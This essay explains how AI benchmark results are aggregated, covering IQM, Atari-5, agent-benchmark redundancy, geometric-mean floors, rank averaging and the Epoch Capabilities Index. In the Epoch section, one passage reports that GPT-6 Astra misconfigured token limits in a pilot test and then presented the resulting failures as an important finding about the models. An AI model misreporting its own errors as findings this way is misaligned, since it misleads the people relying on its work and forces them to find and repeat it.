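The remedy would actually do harm here. Take an agent that passes 370 of 500 tasks, or 74%. The IQM drops the lowest 125 results, which are all failures, and the highest 125, which are all passes. Of the 250 that remain, 245 are passes, so the IQM is 98%. In general, for a success rate p between 25% and 75%:

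IQM = (p − 0.25) / 0.5

Every agent that passes more than 75% of the tasks would get 100%, so the best agents would all tie. The median is worse, because it would give 100% to any agent that passes more than half the tasks.

Other parts of rliable are useful if each agent attempts each task several times. A performance profile of single attempts shows only the success rate, since that is the share of attempts that score above any threshold between 0 and 1. But evaluators can plot the share of tasks that an agent passes in more than 20%, 50% or 80% of its attempts, which, like pass^k, shows how consistent the agent is. Agarwal and colleagues warn that profiles built from averages like these are biased if there are few runs. Their stratified bootstrap also needs repeated attempts, because with one attempt per task it would draw the same result for that task every time and give an interval of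 zero width.

For a single benchmark, then, the plain success rate is a sensible average, but it depends on the mix of tasks the designers chose, which may not be clear from the benchmark's name. Suppose agent A passes 80% of web tasks and 40% of coding tasks, while agent B passes 50% and 80%. On a benchmark with 60 web and 40 coding tasks, A wins 64% to 62%. With 40 web and 60 coding tasks, B wins 68% to 56%.

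Averages over several benchmarks are also hard to interpret because the same success rate can be poor on one benchmark and excellent on another. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) collected published results on ten agent benchmarks and found that the median agent succeeded on 72.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23.3% of those in CORE-Bench Hard. A success rate of 40% would be well below the median on the first and well above it on the second. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that benchmarks also differ sharply in how reliably they rank models. An equal-weighted average gives a benchmark that ranks models mostly by chance as much influence as one that ranks them reliably.

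### Five games that predict 57

If many tasks resemble each other, a benchmark contains less information than its size suggests. This overlap turned out to be useful on Atari, where testing an agent on all 57 games takes a lot of computation. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023) note in *Atari-5* that of 17 algorithms with full results on a popular website, only one came from a research group outside Google and DeepMind. They looked for a few games whose scores would predict the median over all 57.

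They started with the published scores of 62 algorithms and took logarithms, so that games with huge scores wouldn't dominate. They then tried every possible set of five games, nearly four million in all, and gave the games in each set the weights that best predicted the median:

predicted log median = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + c₅z₅

where z is the logarithm of (1 + the human-normalised score in per cent) on a game and c is that game's weight. They allowed no negative weights, so an agent that improves on every game can never get a lower prediction. They chose the set that worked best on algorithms left out of the fitting. It consists of Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert, and it usually predicts the 57-game median to within 10%, at less than a tenth of the cost.

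Some games predict the median far better than others. Zaxxon alone accounts for 90% of its variation, and a single game predicts it better than the seven games in an early DQN paper. Pong and Tennis predict almost nothing, probably because most algorithms easily reach the highest possible score. The hardest exploration games are also poor predictors, because many algorithms do no better on them than random play. Double Dunk is one of the weakest predictors on its own, and presumably made the best five because it adds something the other four lack.

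Atari-5 has the same weaknesses as the median it predicts. An agent that learns to play Montezuma's Revenge but otherwise plays as before gets the same Atari-5 score. Researchers who tune their agents on the five games could also raise the predicted median without raising the true one.

### Redundant agent tasks

The closest equivalent for language-model agents is *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which ran eight models, each in two harnesses, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. The computing cost more than $300,000. For the 52 benchmarks with at least ten tasks, three representative tasks from each ranked the 16 systems in nearly the same order as the whole benchmark did. The average rank correlation was 0.923, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.99 for WideSearch, whose tasks are much alike, but only 0.75 for CyberGym,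 whose tasks are more varied.

Whole benchmarks also overlapped. Shi and colleagues picked 12 of the 54 benchmarks, and each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12.

Three tasks may still be too few to choose between two leading models. The eight models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and a few tasks can tell such different models apart. Over a range that wide, the correlation can be high even when many similar systems are ranked in the wrong order. Three pass-or-fail tasks with three attempts each also allow only ten different totals, so some of the 16 systems must tie.

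Many tasks in the study did little to separate the systems. On 22.0% of them, the average score across all systems was above 90%, and on another 14.6% it was below 10%. These tasks barely affect how the systems rank, but they raise or lower every system's score. If every system passes 50 of 100 tasks and none passes another 30, all success rates lie between 50% and 70%, and a system that doubles its passes on the remaining 20 tasks from 10 to 20 rises only from 60% to 70%.

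Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes testing new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. The reasoning comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists use to design exams. The information that a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's chance of passing. This is 0.25 for a task with an even chance and 0.05 for one with a 95% chance, so a middling task is worth about five very easy ones.

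Across the benchmarks in the main test, the rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. In the hardest test, the agents used harnesses that had played no part in choosing the tasks, and the best selection method still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Predictions of success rates were much worse, and on one web benchmark they were less accurate than guessing the average for every agent. A short suite can therefore be enough to rank agents but not enough to claim that one passes 74% of tasks. The rule also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode had only four.

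Tasks that hardly help to rank today's agents may still be worth keeping for other reasons. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) identifies 28 tasks in its own benchmark that at least 95% of the systems pass, and lists them as candidates for replacement. Of these, 26 test whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct, and an evaluator would want to know if the next agent failed them.

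Very hard tasks need a different check because some are broken, as OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified. Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest candidates from more than 30 benchmarks, and the reviewers rejected about a third as faulty. After several rounds of review and repair, 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks remained. The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 28.0% of them. That score reflects how the tasks were selected as much as it reflects the agent, because the researchers kept only tasks on which three earlier leading models succeeded in at most a third of their attempts.

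### New game tests and the old problem

Some recent tests of language models count points again, so their designers have to deal with unlike scales just as Atari researchers did. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, with people checking and refining them. They then compared seven models with 106 people, who played each game for two minutes. A model's score on a game is a percentage of the median human's:

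score = 100 × model's points / median human's points

Unlike the Atari formula, this formula doesn't subtract the score of random play, so a model can get some credit on an easy game for pressing keys at random. Scores below 1 count as 1, and scores above 10,000 count as 10,000. The overall result is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n scores.

A geometric mean tames outliers. If a model's score on one of the 100 games jumps from 100 to 10,000, an ordinary mean rises by 99 points, while the geometric mean rises by less than 5% of its value. But a single zero would make the whole product zero, which is why the formula needs a floor, and the choice of floor matters a great deal. Suppose a model scores 100 on half the games and zero on the rest:

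- with a floor of 1, the result is √(100 × 1) = 10
- with a floor of 0.1, it is √(100 × 0.1) ≈ 3.2

The first model would look three times as good as the second, although they played identically.

The best model in the study scored 8.5%, but this result depends on the floor. All the models scored below 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games. If the best model was at the floor on 35 of the 100 games, its geometric mean on the other 65 was about 27%. If those 35 scores were all true zeros, a floor of 0.1 would have cut the overall score from 8.5% to about 3.8%. The 8.5% therefore averages games on which the model scored almost nothing with games on which it did perhaps a quarter as well as a person, so it doesn't describe the model's play on a typical game. Ying and colleagues show the full distribution of scores, which makes this split visible, and no reasonable floor would bring any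 of these models near human level.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo et al., 2026) avoids the scale problem by using ranks. Models played 20 Atari games in 30-second windows, ten times each. It ranks the models by score on each game, then orders them by average rank. This method needs no human reference score or floor, and no single game can dominate the average.

However, ranks don't show the size of a lead. Agents that had trained on a particular game came first on 14 of the 16 games for which such agents were available, but the raw scores, which Fu and colleagues also publish, are needed to tell whether they won narrowly or by a factor of ten.

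An average rank also depends on who else is in the comparison. In this invented example, agent A beats agent B on two games out of three, and then two more agents join. They finish behind both A and B on the first two games but between them on the third:

| Agent and comparison | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, against B only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, against A only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
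| A, with two more agents | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, with two more agents | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B now leads, though neither A nor B has played differently. This can happen in *AtariBench* because it lists some models several times, at different levels of reasoning effort.

Fu and colleagues check whether each game's scores distinguish between models, which Atari researchers rarely did. They test whether the best model clearly beats random play, whether the top quarter of models clearly beats the bottom quarter, and whether scores differ more between models than chance would explain. Eighteen games passed at least two of these tests, and the other two passed one. A similar check would have shown that Pong and the hardest exploration games were poor ways to compare most published algorithms.

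### One index for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges results from many benchmarks without averaging them directly. Epoch AI uses a model from the same family as item response theory. It gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, then finds the values that best fit all the known results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

The main advantage is that models don't all need to have taken the same tests. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 40% on a hard one, and a third model takes both and scores 70% and 10%. With a slope of 1 for both benchmarks, the formula places A 1.35 units above the third model and B 1.79 units above it. B therefore ranks as more capable, whereas a plain average would put A far ahead. Ranking B higher seems right, since it scored four times as high as the third model on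 the hard benchmark, which A didn't take.

Overlap between benchmarks is another argument for an index. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed 4,576 models on a leaderboard of six question-answering benchmarks and estimated that the six scores contained about 1.7 independent signals. Shi and colleagues found that a single shared factor explained most of the variation among their agents. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so one number can capture much of the difference between weak and strong models.

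It captures less of the difference between two strong models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the index by subject:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. A programmer who relied on the overall index would have picked the weaker of the two models for programming. Scores can also change after a model's release. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1 at 166. Fable 5.1 had gained two points by then, presumably because Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in.

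The choice of benchmarks also depends on a judgement about what matters, and some designers make theirs explicit. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a composite of 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately leave out government and real estate. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells analysis of the AI industry, and their weighting may suit its clients better than a hospital or a school. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on their composite, although they call it bad at software engineering.

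### Epoch's own work

Epoch has also tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, and the results show how much an index can miss. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October version of the test, which covered 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Graders marked each result against a list of what they would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the items on average.

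A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over, but a model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, because the items it met may have been the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Somebody at Epoch would have had to notice the mistake and repeat the work.

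In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the next generation of models. The two models roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra was higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra, yet it averaged the same 65% as its predecessor had in October.

The 17-point gap doesn't make the index wrong, because the index mostly reflects abilities that standard benchmarks can grade automatically. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended tasks that call for judgement. The gap is also approximate. If the November test had about as many tasks as the October one, each task was worth about 9 points, and large differences on two or three could account for the whole gap. Still, a company that wants to automate research like Epoch's would learn more from a dozen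 of its own tasks than from the tie on the index.

Pass-or-fail grading would have hidden the gap between the two models, because none of the six models in the November test met Epoch's standard on any task and all six would have scored zero. The remaining tasks are also hard partly because of how they were selected. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.
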